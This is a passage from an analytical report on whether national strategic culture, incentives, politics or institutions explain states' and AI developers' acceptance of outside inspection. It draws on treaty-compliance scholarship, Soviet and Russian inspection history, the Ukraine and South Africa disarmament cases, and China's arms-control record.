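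By accepting inspection, a hypothetical developer would gain $100 million in sales and avoid $20 million in penalties, but would face $60 million in leakage risk and $10 million in direct costs. The gains total $120 million and the ordinary costs $70 million, so the developer would refuse only if the cultural cost, c, exceeded $50 million. If the sales were worth only $60 million, the gains would fall to $80 million, and a cultural cost above $10 million would lead it to refuse. If they were worth $40 million, the gains would be $60 million, and the developer would refuse even if c were zero.

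Culture therefore changes the decision only in close cases. If market value were spread evenly from 0 to 200 across many developers, with the other figures unchanged, a cultural cost of 10 would change the decision of the 5% whose market value is between 50 and 60. A cultural cost of 50 would change the decision of 25%. A country's culture could also favour inspection, which would make c negative. The developer with a market value of 40 would accept if c were below −10.

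Politics and institutions affect the other terms. A new government might raise the penalties for refusing, and a secure room for evaluators might lower the leakage risk. If the room reduced that risk from 60 to 30, the developer with a market value of 40 would accept as long as c was below 20. An observer might mistake the effect of the room for an increase in the country's trust.

The inequality is a simplification, and its weakest part is the distinction between l and c. An official who distrusts foreigners will probably also think they are more likely to steal secrets. If the analyst uses that official's estimate of the leakage risk, some of the cultural influence is already in l, and adding c counts it twice. The analyst could instead use an estimate from security specialists in a third country and treat the difference between the two estimates as part of c. Part of that difference might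 still come from what the official knows about past thefts rather than from culture.

A legal ban is also an exception to the rule about close cases. If wary officials make it a crime to admit a foreign inspector, the legal risk of accepting becomes so great that market value hardly matters. Culture could then explain refusals even by developers with a great deal to gain from inspection. But a forecaster who had read the law would predict those refusals without coding anyone's beliefs, so culture would improve the forecast mainly in the years before the law passed.

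### Why would a developer or a government break its word?

A developer's incentives can change after it promises to accept inspection. With a market value of 100 and a cultural cost of 20, the developer gains 30 by accepting. If the inspection later threatens to delay a product and cost the developer another 40, it would be 10 better off breaking its promise, unless the breach costs it more than 10.

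Chayes and Chayes thought that calculations of this kind explain few breaches of treaties. They assumed that governments generally keep their agreements, and conceded that nobody could prove this statistically, any more than a realist could prove the opposite. They found it plausible because officials don't have time to reconsider the advantages and disadvantages of every obligation, so they follow the rule. An official who proposes an outright violation also has to do more persuading than one who proposes a convenient interpretation.

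Chayes and Chayes traced most apparent breaches to ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, or the time that social and economic changes take. One of their examples of ambiguity is the treaty that restricted American and Soviet missile defences. In the 1980s the Reagan administration set up a legal unit in the Defense Department to check each test of its space-based system against detailed internal rules. The unit applied the rules conscientiously, and the administration declared that it had complied with the treaty. But the rules were secret, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and Chayes and Chayes doubted that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis. Classified standards for testing AI models could easily lead to the same dispute.

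A government's capacity to enforce rules matters most when a treaty is aimed at private companies. A government can stop its own nuclear tests by deciding to, but to cut sulphur dioxide emissions it has to pass a law, write regulations and make power stations and drivers obey them. An agreement on AI inspection would also need this kind of enforcement. A government could sign it in good faith and then find that its testing office lacked the staff or the legal right to enter a data centre.

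The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally good but disputed the reason. They compared treaties with school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75% has done any harm, so she attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make about the same small number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking the possibility that her own orchestras now choose easier pieces.

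Governments can likewise choose easy treaties. Downs and colleagues define an agreement's depth as how far it requires a state to depart from what it would otherwise have done. The SALT II arms agreement required little of either side. It reduced the number of missile launchers and bombers, but it let each side increase its missiles with multiple warheads by 40%. With cruise missiles included, the total number of nuclear weapons could grow by 50 to 70%.

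A simple model of tariffs shows why deeper agreements need more enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each would gain from cheating on a mutual reduction. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. As the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the retaliation has to last longer. Even permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37%. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the link between depth and enforcement applies much more widely.

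They also did not believe that ambiguity and incapacity explain the breaches that do occur. The naval limits agreed in Washington after the First World War allowed the United States to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the two it built were closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20%. Navies know what their ships weigh, so these breaches are hard to attribute to ambiguity or incapacity. Culture also does not easily explain why three such different countries broke the rules in much the same way.

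The START treaty, signed at the end of the Cold War, gives Chayes and Chayes some support, because it cut accountable nuclear warheads by about 40% with little provision for punishing a breach. Downs and colleagues replied that it was unclear how much the treaty itself had changed, because the Soviet political system that had built the weapons no longer existed and nobody knew what its successor would have done without the treaty.

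AI companies' compliance record fits parts of both accounts. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made in 2023 and 2024, using 30 yes-or-no indicators and evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting the numerical parameters of unreleased models, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

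Ambiguity could explain much of this. Wang and colleagues found the wording often vague, and some signatories had promised to protect models although they largely didn't develop any. A zero also means only that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, and companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements private. But securing a model against theft is expensive, and Downs and colleagues would expect companies to perform poorly on an expensive promise with no penalty for breaking it. National strategic culture can explain little of the spread between 13% and 83%, because nearly all the companies are American.

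The same promise can also be deeper for one company than for another. When the signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire outside auditors, Anthropic already had METR's researchers working inside the company, so the promise required much less of it than of a company that had never let an evaluator in. Stan reported that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, which makes the promise shallower still. Even if every signatory kept it, a forecaster would learn little about how those companies would treat a foreign inspector.

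### Do commitments change behaviour?

Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had done anything they would not have done anyway. Treaty researchers face the same problem, which has led to an unusually clear dispute about the selection effect, the distortion that arises when parties join only the agreements they already meant to keep.

The dispute concerns Article VIII of the IMF's treaty, which Grieco and colleagues also studied. A government that accepts it agrees, among other things, to let residents obtain foreign currency to pay for current transactions such as imports. The American political scientist Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted it were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict these payments than similar governments that had not. She argued that accepting it increased the damage to a government's reputation if it later went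 back on its policy.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that the signatories were different from the start. She compared the problem with a medical trial in which people choose for themselves whether to take a drug. The sick take it and the healthy don't, so a later comparison of their health says little about the drug. With treaties the bias runs the other way, because the healthiest countries sign up and make the treatment look effective.

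Von Stein's data covered up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed. The IMF encouraged this, since it generally wanted members to remove their restrictions before signing. Once von Stein accounted for the other measured influences, governments within four years of signing behaved no differently from those that had already signed. She then used a statistical model designed to account for unmeasured reasons for signing, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy. The estimated effect of the treaty fell to 13 points, and she concluded that the legal commitment did little by itself.

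Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both select which governments join and constrain what they do afterward. A government that expects consequences for breaking its word will sign only if it means to comply, and those same consequences give it a reason to keep complying when circumstances change. It may also improve its policies before signing because it plans to sign, in which case some of that earlier improvement is an effect of the treaty.

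Simmons and Hopkins also found that selection accounted for little of the gap between the two estimates. When they ran von Stein's model assuming no selection bias, the effect for a country one year after its last restriction was 16 points. Allowing for selection reduced it to 13. Most of the remaining gap came from other modelling choices, especially how each study handled the time since a country's last restriction. When they instead compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, they got an effect close to the original one.

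Simmons and Hopkins make the stronger case on the size of the effect, although matching countries on what researchers can measure does not remove hidden differences such as political will. Von Stein's warning still applies fully to AI, where there are far fewer cases and governments and companies largely write their own commitments. Simply comparing signatories with non-signatories would be badly misleading. In her data, signatories had restrictions in 26% of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76%, but no one in the dispute attributes the whole gap to the treaty.

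Studying only the developers that accept inspection can also hide an effect of culture. In the earlier example, a developer with penalties of 20, leakage risk of 60 and direct costs of 10 accepts when the sales it would keep by accepting are worth more than 50 plus the cultural cost. If that cost is 5 in an open country and 45 in a wary one, developers accept when those sales are worth more than 55 in the open country and more than 95 in the wary one. The few that accept in the wary country have the most sales to lose, so they may well keep their promises better than the others. An analyst who looked only at acceptors could conclude that culture doesn't matter, or even that suspicion of foreigners makes companies more reliable. To avoid this mistake, she would have to include the developers that refused, and compare acceptors with similar sales at stake.

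### Predictions that could separate the explanations

All four routes can lead to a refusal, so a refusal alone supports none of them. They differ in what should change the decision.

| Explanation | Who should accept | What should change the decision | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic culture | Developers in countries whose security officials are less suspicious of outsiders, given equal sales and legal duties | A different inspector asking for the same access | Documented suspicion that never becomes a law or an instruction |
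| Commercial incentives | Developers with the most to gain from customers or markets that demand testing, whatever their country | A new market requirement, or better protection for trade secrets | Refusal of a cheap test that reveals no secrets and opens a large market |
| Domestic politics | Developers whose current government and its allies favour testing | An election, a lobbying campaign, or a transfer of responsibility between agencies | A policy that survives all of these unchanged |
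| Institutional limits | Developers that a competent inspector with legal authority has asked | New legal powers, more evaluators or security clearances | Continued refusal after capable inspectors become available |

On Chayes and Chayes's account, breaches should be most common where the wording is vague or the government lacks staff, and clearer rules and technical help should reduce them. Downs and colleagues would expect breaches to increase as commitments demand larger changes in conduct, even when the wording is clear, unless the penalties also increase. If a good record is instead due to selection, meaning that the developers that sign are those already inclined to comply, any change in their conduct should come before they sign, and a developer that signs under outside pressure should comply less than those that volunteer.

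If culture also explains compliance, developers from wary countries should break their commitments more often than other developers with equally deep commitments, similar sales at stake and similar penalties for a breach. Finding enough such developers to compare will be difficult, because the White House accord has six signatories, all American.

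## Has strategic culture predicted who joins and keeps arms control agreements?

Arms control has a much longer record than AI governance. Governments have negotiated over nuclear weapons since 1946. Some of the resulting agreements let foreign inspectors into missile bases, which is the closest equivalent to the level 5 inspections proposed for AI. Only a few researchers have used this record to test strategic culture directly.

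### Ten case studies for the Pentagon

The broadest attempt was the *Comparative Strategic Cultures Curriculum Project* (2006), run by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a US Defense Department agency that works against weapons of mass destruction. It commissioned studies of the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, North Korea, Syria and al-Qaeda. Jeannie Johnson, who wrote the project's essay on method, explained that contributors had to examine how strategic culture influenced decisions to follow international norms on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, or to acquire, spread or use these weapons.

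The authors shared a definition of strategic culture as the beliefs, assumptions and "modes of behavior" that a group draws from common experience and accepted stories, and that "determine appropriate ends and means for achieving security objectives". Counting behaviour as part of culture made the argument circular in the way Johnston had complained about. By using the word "determine", the authors also assumed the influence they had to investigate.

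According to the project's syllabus, all ten of its cases were regimes that had sought, acquired or spread weapons of mass destruction. The project therefore couldn't show whether similar cultures also exist in countries that decided against such weapons. It had no case like Sweden, which looked into building a nuclear bomb and then joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the treaty, all members except five recognised nuclear powers promise not to have nuclear weapons.

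Jeannie Johnson also wrote that the most interesting decisions were those that realism and other theories had difficulty explaining. Studying those decisions will turn up cases in which culture mattered, but it can't show how often it does. The authors had to judge how important culture was relative to other factors without a common scale, and none made dated forecasts that anyone could score later. This is less surprising given that the project was meant to produce an undergraduate course.

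Some of its practical advice is still useful. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the Russian case study, recommended checking how well a government's rhetoric had matched its past behaviour before relying on that rhetoric. The North Korean study describes how the country's leaders knowingly spread a false story during the Korean War that the United States was using biological weapons. A researcher coding their statements would have recorded a belief they didn't hold.

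Kerry Kartchner, a State Department official who contributed to the project, came closer to a testable claim. Kartchner, in *Strategic Culture and WMD Decision Making*, proposed that a state is most likely to reject an international regime on such weapons under three conditions:

- The people who maintain the culture consider rejection rational in its own terms, for instance because they think a hostile group wrote the rules.
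- They expect rejection to bring about an outcome that the culture endorses.
- Rejection is among the responses that the culture treats as acceptable.

Kartchner worded the conditions to cover "rejection or adherence", so a state can satisfy them whether it joins a treaty or stays out. Before making a forecast from them, an analyst would have to establish which choice officials saw as rational and acceptable. The example in the first condition is the most promising. If officials object to a rule because of who wrote it, they should accept much the same rule from another author, and an analyst could check whether they do.

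Kartchner's account of Iran suggests that leaders can set aside even a clear cultural rule. He says Iran's leaders at first rejected chemical weapons because the Prophet Muhammad had prohibited poison. Then Iraq used gas against Iranian soldiers in the 1980s, and other countries did little about it. In response, Ayatollah Khomeini reversed the policy after intense debate with the military and the clerics, and Iranian leaders then treated his decision as a religious precedent. A forecast based on the prohibition would have been right only until Iran had a strong reason to ignore it.

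Kartchner also observed that nearly every state that started a nuclear weapons programme outside the NPT did so soon after a defeat, a humiliation or some other crisis. A forecaster might therefore learn more from a country's last few years than from its traditions, although he thought culture shaped how leaders understood such events.

### Ukraine's price

Kartchner's main evidence on joining treaties was a 1996 study of Ukraine and Belarus by the political scientists Glenn Chafetz, Hillel Abramson and Suzette Grillot. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, both countries had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory. The United States and others wanted them to send the weapons to Russia and join the NPT as non-nuclear states.

 

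Chafetz and his colleagues found that Belarusians were culturally inclined to accommodate other countries and so likely to do what those countries expected. Ukrainians saw themselves as more distinct from Russia than Belarusians did, and they had a Cossack tradition. They also tended to picture their country as a great power like France or Russia, which made nuclear weapons seem appropriate.

Strategic culture was consistent with Belarus's readiness to give up nuclear weapons and Ukraine's reluctance to do so. Belarus joined the NPT as a non-nuclear state in July 1993, and Ukraine did the same in December 1994. Ukraine took longer, as its culture would have suggested, but a forecast that it would keep the weapons would have been wrong.

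Ukraine obtained compensation, funding and security assurances before it joined. In the Trilateral Statement of January 1994, Russia agreed to compensate Ukraine for the warheads by supplying its nuclear power stations with fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. The United States promised at least $175 million towards dismantling the weapons. In Budapest that December, the United States, Britain and Russia also assured Ukraine that they would respect its borders and not attack it.

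The assurances were weaker than Ukraine had wanted. According to *Assurances Are Not Guarantees*, American officials stated on the record that "guarantee" in the Russian and Ukrainian texts had only the weaker meaning of the English word "assurance". Steven Pifer, one of the American negotiators, later explained that they "were not prepared to extend a military commitment".

Culture may therefore have led Ukraine to demand more for giving up its weapons without changing its decision to do so. In terms of the earlier inequality, the fuel, money and assurances would then have outweighed its cultural resistance. But Ukraine could have demanded as much whatever its culture, because it had far more strategic weapons to give up than Belarus and more reason to fear Russia. Two countries are too few to separate these explanations.

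Grillot later co-wrote a different account. Long and Grillot (2000), in *Ideas, Beliefs, and Nuclear Policies*, estimated that Ukraine inherited about 2,500 tactical and 1,500 strategic weapons. They argued that Ukraine gave them up because its leaders saw it as part of the Western community of liberal democracies and expected the West to accept it more readily without the weapons. Ideas about the nation were therefore used to explain Ukraine's hesitation in the earlier study and its disarmament in the later one. Ukrainian leaders could have held both sets of ideas, but a forecaster in 1992 would have needed to know which would prevail.

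Long and Grillot's other case was South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. They argued that its white leaders saw the country as Western throughout. During the Cold War, these leaders thought a bomb would keep the West from abandoning them, but afterwards they thought it would exclude them from the West. If this is right, the same identity led South Africa both to build the weapons and to give them up, and an analyst who knew only that identity could not have predicted either decision.

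Kazakhstan, which also inherited Soviet nuclear weapons and joined the NPT as a non-nuclear state, would make a useful third case. Budjeryn (2016) examined the treaty's role in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, and noted that scholars disagreed about how it affects disarmament. The treaty gave each government a recognised non-nuclear status to adopt, whatever its culture.

The two countries' compliance differed from what their initial attitudes might suggest. Ukraine signed reluctantly but sent its last warheads to Russia in 1996. Russia broke its assurances in 2014 by annexing Crimea.

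### Nuclear rivals since 1949

*Balance of Threat, Balance of Mind* (Bonin, 2016) avoids some of the problems of studying only two countries by comparing seven pairs of nuclear rivals, such as India and Pakistan, from 1949 to 2010. It divides their history into 37 pairings of leaders, such as Nixon and Brezhnev, and examines which pairings committed to arms control.

Bonin used qualitative comparative analysis, a method suited to a few dozen cases. The researcher scores each case from 0 to 1 on several conditions and on the outcome, then looks for combinations of conditions that regularly accompany the outcome. Bonin chose five conditions:

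- how close the two nuclear arsenals were in size
- how close the two countries were in conventional military strength
- how intense their rivalry was, judged by military disputes over the previous ten years
- how similar their policies were on using nuclear weapons first
- how similar their doctrines were in flexibility, meaning the range of nuclear options they offered leaders

A pairing scored 0 on the outcome if it made no commitment, 0.6 if it agreed to measures that restrained weapons or made them more transparent, and 1 if it reduced or eliminated some weapons. Bonin counted scores of 0.6 and above as arms control.

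No single condition passed his test for necessity. Similar nuclear arsenals came closest, with a consistency score of 0.83 against a threshold of 0.9. He concluded that the most ambitious agreements followed when the rivals had similar forces and at least partly similar doctrines, a combination he called a balance of force and mind. More modest agreements were possible between hostile rivals whose doctrines differed completely.

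Doctrine is the closest thing in the study to strategic culture. One can test how well it predicts arms control by forecasting arms control whenever doctrine scores 0.6 or more in Bonin's data.

| Forecast arms control when | Correct forecasts out of 37 |
|---|---|
| Nuclear arsenals are similar in size | 34 |
| Doctrines are similarly flexible | 31 |
| First-use policies are similar | 25 |
| Never | 21 |

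Both measures of doctrine predict agreements better than always guessing that there will be none. But all ten pairings with similarly flexible doctrines also had similar arsenals, so flexibility doesn't improve a yes-or-no forecast that already accounts for arsenal similarity. First-use policy is a weaker predictor than flexibility. China and India agreed on almost nothing despite having matching policies, and India and Pakistan reached several agreements despite having opposite ones.

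Doctrine may matter more for the depth of an agreement. All five pairings that scored 1 had similarly flexible doctrines, but Ford and Brezhnev also had such doctrines and scored only 0.6.

If anything, these results overstate how well doctrine predicts commitments. Where official statements were lacking, Bonin inferred doctrine from the weapons a country had deployed, so his measure includes some of the behaviour that a culturalist would want to explain. The cases also overlap heavily, since 15 of the 37 involve the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. Bonin scored commitments, so his results provide little evidence about whether anyone cheated.

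### What happens when nobody enforces the rules?

Researchers can rarely observe the same officials with and without enforcement in arms control, but they could with parking rules in New York. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Fisman and Miguel (2007) studied United Nations diplomats, who could ignore parking fines until late 2002 because they had diplomatic immunity. The diplomats came from 149 countries but mostly worked in the same part of Manhattan and faced the same rules, so differences in their behaviour could reveal norms they had brought from home.

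Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, UN diplomats in New York ran up more than 150,000 unpaid parking tickets, worth over $18 million in fines. Kuwait's diplomats averaged 249 unpaid violations each per year, Egypt's 141 and Italy's about 15. Diplomats from Norway, Sweden, Canada and Japan left few or no tickets unpaid, even though nobody could punish them. Diplomats from countries with a reputation for corruption generally left more tickets unpaid, even after Fisman and Miguel allowed for income, region and other differences.

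In October 2002 the State Department let New York City take away the diplomatic plates of cars with several unpaid parking tickets. Violations fell by about 98%. Annual violations per diplomat dropped from 249 to 0.15 for Kuwait, from 141 to 0.33 for Egypt and from 15 to 0.8 for Italy. Fisman and Miguel concluded that norms and enforcement both mattered, but that enforcement appeared to matter more in this setting.

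The study measured corruption norms, not strategic culture, and parking violations have little to do with national security. Even corruption norms only roughly predicted how diplomats from individual countries behaved. The raw correlation between a country's corruption ranking and its diplomats' unpaid tickets was about 0.18 in absolute value, so the ranking accounted for roughly 3% of the variation. Kuwait had the worst parking record, although surveys rated it as fairly free of corruption.

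Diplomats also left more tickets unpaid the longer they stayed in New York, and the increase was especially large among those from countries with little corruption. Good norms seem to have weakened once diplomats learned that they would not be punished for breaking the rules. In an earlier version of the study, *Cultures of Corruption*, Fisman and Miguel also found more violations among officials from countries where the public viewed the United States less favourably. This finding is closer to strategic culture because it concerns attitudes to the country that made the rules.

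Most current AI commitments set no fixed penalty for developers who break them, much like New York's parking rules for diplomats before 2002. If the comparison holds, norms should influence compliance most now and much less once enforcement begins. A developer's good record in the first year of a voluntary agreement would also be weak evidence of how it will behave in the fifth. The comparison does not extend to treaties between great powers, because no outside authority could have penalized the Soviet Union as the city penalized diplomats.

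### The Soviet Union admits inspectors

For decades the Soviet Union looked like the best example of a strategic culture that prevented inspection. Its leaders often described inspection as espionage. They objected to the inspections in the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, and in 1955 they rejected President Eisenhower's proposal that each side photograph the other's territory from the air. Under the first treaty limiting strategic arms, signed in 1972, each side monitored the other mainly by satellite.

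The Soviet Union generally refused inspections on its soil, but in talks on a nuclear test ban in late 1962, Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three a year. The Americans wanted more and never went below seven. In 1963 the two sides settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. An analyst who coded Soviet culture as closed to all inspection would have misread these talks, in which the governments were arguing about how many inspections to allow.

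Soviet policy on inspection changed quickly after Mikhail Gorbachev became leader in March 1985. In January 1986 he said the Soviet Union would accept on-site inspection as part of nuclear disarmament. That September, in Stockholm, his government agreed to let foreign inspectors observe military activities on Soviet territory. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, opened missile bases to inspectors from the other side, and let American inspectors live beside a Soviet missile factory for up to 13 years.

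In early 1987, American negotiators asked for the right to inspect almost any suspicious site at short notice. Once the Soviet side accepted the principle and wanted the same access in return, American intelligence agencies and defence companies worried about their secrets. The United States withdrew the demand that August, and the final treaty limited inspections to listed sites. Despite an American tradition of openness, officials were unwilling to open every American factory, and they had found it easier to demand intrusive inspection while they expected Moscow to refuse.

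A forecaster who relied on Soviet strategic culture would have had an excellent record until 1986. Suppose she put the chance that Moscow would agree to on-site inspection at 5% every year from 1946. Over 40 years of refusal and one of acceptance, her Brier score would be about 0.02, where 0 is perfect. Someone who knew nothing about Russia and expected each year to be like the last would have scored about the same, and both would have missed the change in 1986, when a correct forecast would have been most valuable.

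### Did Soviet culture change, or only its leader?

Bonin's data suggest that something outside his five conditions affected arms control. Reagan's pairing with Brezhnev and his successor Yuri Andropov scores the same as his pairing with Gorbachev on four of the conditions. The fifth differs slightly because the rivalry was a little less intense by Gorbachev's time. Yet the first pairing scores 0.6 on arms control, entirely for keeping to earlier agreements, and the second scores 1.

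Incentives explain part of the change. The Soviet economy was growing slowly, the arms race was expensive, and Gorbachev wanted to spend more on reform. But the economy had been in trouble since the 1970s, and Brezhnev and his immediate successors had not opened missile bases to American inspectors. A forecaster who looked only at economic decline might have predicted the change but would have struggled to say when it would come.

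Culturalists reply that Gorbachev's "new thinking" was itself a cultural change. Earlier Soviet leaders had mostly assumed that they could make their country safer by making its rivals less safe. Gorbachev told a Communist Party congress in February 1986 that security between the Soviet Union and the United States could only be mutual, in which case an inspection that reassured the Americans also helped the Soviet Union. Some Soviet foreign policy experts had been discussing similar ideas with Westerners for years, so scholars did not invent this explanation afterwards.

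An analyst reading that speech could have revised her forecast seven months before the Stockholm agreement. But Gorbachev had already offered on-site inspection in January, so he introduced the new language and the new policy at about the same time. The speech was good evidence of what he intended to do but much weaker evidence that Soviet security officials in general had changed their beliefs.

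The army's part in the decision supports the same conclusion. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, went to Stockholm to announce that the Soviet Union would accept inspection. He had fought in the Second World War and spent his whole career in the armed forces, which had resisted inspection. If the leader insisted, officers like him could carry out the new policy without sharing the ideas behind it.

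Gorbachev's reversal also took less than two years, which is too fast for a change in strategic culture by Gray's standard. Ideas mattered a great deal in 1986, but they were the ideas of a new leader and his advisers. Calling them strategic culture would mean giving up the claim that strategic culture is lasting, and its durability was supposed to make it useful for prediction.

### Russia stops inspections

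Russia continued to accept inspections long after Gorbachev and his "new thinking" had gone. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. American inspectors kept visiting Russian bases even after Russia annexed Crimea.

The visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying it could not let American inspectors into its nuclear sites while the United States and its NATO allies were seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Messmer (2026), in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, also attributed the suspension to Russia's wish to keep American inspectors out.

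The war seems to explain this better than the return of an old Russian fear of encirclement, because a government at war has obvious reasons to keep out inspectors from a country that is arming its enemy. Russia's strategic culture had presumably not changed much between 2019 and 2023. A change of leader, which had made the difference in 1986, doesn't explain it either, because Putin had been president or prime minister throughout the years in which Russia admitted inspectors under New START.

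Russia also separated inspection from the rest of the treaty. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported that data exchanges stopped in 2023 as well, although both governments said they were still observing the numerical limits. Each had to check the other's compliance by satellite and other remote methods. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year after the treaty ended, but his offer did not include inspections or data exchanges. Messmer thought Putin's main motive was probably cost, since Russia needed its money for the war.

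In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile prohibited by the INF Treaty. Russia denied this and stayed in the treaty, which collapsed in 2019 after the United States withdrew. In *Calling Putin's Bluff (Or Not?)*, Rowe (2018) analysed statements by Russian officials and experts and concluded that Moscow valued the treaty because it helped preserve parity with the United States and because membership supported Russia's reputation as a leader in arms control. Rowe was cautious about whether Russia had broken the treaty, but he cited the nuclear policy expert Amy Woolf, who thought the evidence of a violation was clear. If she was right, a government can care about being seen as a responsible member of a treaty and still break it, and a researcher who used Russia's statements to predict compliance would have been wrong.

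American policy has changed as well. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. In 2021 President Biden agreed to extend New START for five years, but the Trump administration let it expire in February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state responsible for arms control, argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate because it left China free to expand its arsenal. China's buildup is a real strategic change, but it began before Biden agreed to the extension. The change of administration is a more obvious explanation for the reversal than any change in American strategic culture.

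On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their joint statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* reported that they set no timetable for the talks. Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts, but he did not agree to any limits or inspections.

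## Do defensive and non-aligned traditions make states refuse inspection?

Defensive and non-aligned traditions have not made China or India refuse all inspection. International inspectors have visited chemical factories in both countries since the late 1990s. Chinese officials describe a peaceful country that arms only to defend itself and stays out of alliances, and they have never let foreign inspectors examine its nuclear weapons. Xi's caution at Shenzhen fits this pattern. Indian governments also call their nuclear forces defensive, and India helped found the Non-Aligned Movement in 1961. It has refused both the NPT and the treaty banning nuclear tests.

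### What would the two traditions predict?

A defensive norm is the belief that one's own country arms and fights only to protect itself. A government that holds it might welcome inspectors, who could confirm its peaceful intentions and reassure its rivals. Or it might turn them away because it expects to be attacked and thinks an inspector's notes on its missile bases would help the attacker. It might also promise never to use nuclear weapons first, consider that promise enough, and resent being asked for proof.

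A non-aligning norm is the belief that a country should avoid rival blocs' alliances and rules. It should lead a government to refuse inspections designed by Washington or Moscow and to accept those negotiated among all countries on equal terms. Many treaties are hard to assign to either category. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly drafted much of the NPT, but non-aligned countries won changes to it, and nearly all of those countries joined.

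Either tradition could lead a state to accept or refuse inspection, so a forecaster also has to consider conditions she can check before the state decides, such as who wrote the rule, whether comparable countries have the same duties, and what the inspectors would see.

Without such conditions, non-alignment does not predict refusal well. The Non-Aligned Movement has about 120 members, and all but a handful have joined the NPT. The treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. India is one of the few non-aligned countries that refused.

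### China's defensive self-image

In November 2025 China published its first policy paper on arms control since 2005 (Rust, 2025, *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*). The paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025), bases the country's policy on a "cultural tradition of harmony", its socialist nature and its commitment to peaceful development. In it, China promised to strike only after being attacked and never to seek spheres of influence. China has followed a policy of non-alliance since the early 1980s, although it keeps a 1961 defence treaty with North Korea.

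Johnston tested the idea of a peaceful tradition against much older evidence in *Cultural Realism* (2020; first published in 1995), his study of the Ming dynasty. He first checked whether ancient military texts ranked strategies in the same order. He then used similar techniques to study the preferences of Ming officials who dealt with the Mongols between 1368 and 1644, and compared those preferences with the dynasty's policies.

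Johnston judged the Confucian tradition, with its language of virtue and restraint, to be largely symbolic. The ranking that mattered in practice put attack first, defence second and accommodation last, though a ruler was expected to adapt to circumstances. Ming rulers tended to attack when they were strong enough and to defend or make concessions when they weren't. Their strategists thought much as hard-headed strategists elsewhere did, and Johnston concluded that countries' strategic cultures may differ less than scholars of the subject suppose.

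Relative strength does not explain every Ming decision. In the 1540s, although the dynasty was weak, some officials pressed for a campaign to recover territory from the Mongols, partly because they found it intolerable that people they considered barbarians held the land. Here Confucian ideas seem to have made them more aggressive, the opposite of what the official self-image would suggest.

In *Sunzi the Military Classics and the Chinese way of war by punishment*, Stevens (2026) also rejected the claim that China has been uniquely peaceful. He found a preference in both the classics and the Communist period for surprising an enemy with overwhelming force and withdrawing once the enemy had learned its lesson. China's short wars against India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979 fit this description, and Beijing calls both counterattacks in self-defence. A government can therefore sincerely describe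 itself as defensive and still launch a major attack on a neighbour.

However, it is hard to predict from Johnston's result whether China would accept inspectors. Officials who thought like his Ming strategists might hide their weapons while their state was weak, or sign a treaty to gain time. The study is still a good reason to distrust forecasts based on China's peaceful self-image.

### What China has accepted and refused

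Chinese officials denounced the NPT as unfair for years before China joined it in 1992. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and domestic influences on China's arms control and nonproliferation policies*, counted it with the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty as three major treaties that China signed in the 1990s after long attacking them. China saw itself as a defensive power throughout, so that self-image can't explain the change.

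Joining the NPT required little of China. Chinese officials had criticised the treaty's inequality, but it now favoured China, which could keep its weapons as one of the five recognised nuclear powers. The treaty gave nobody the right to inspect those weapons.

The test ban imposed a more substantial limit. China signed it in September 1996, about two months after its last nuclear test. It had conducted 45 tests, compared with 1,030 by the United States. Neither country has ratified the treaty.

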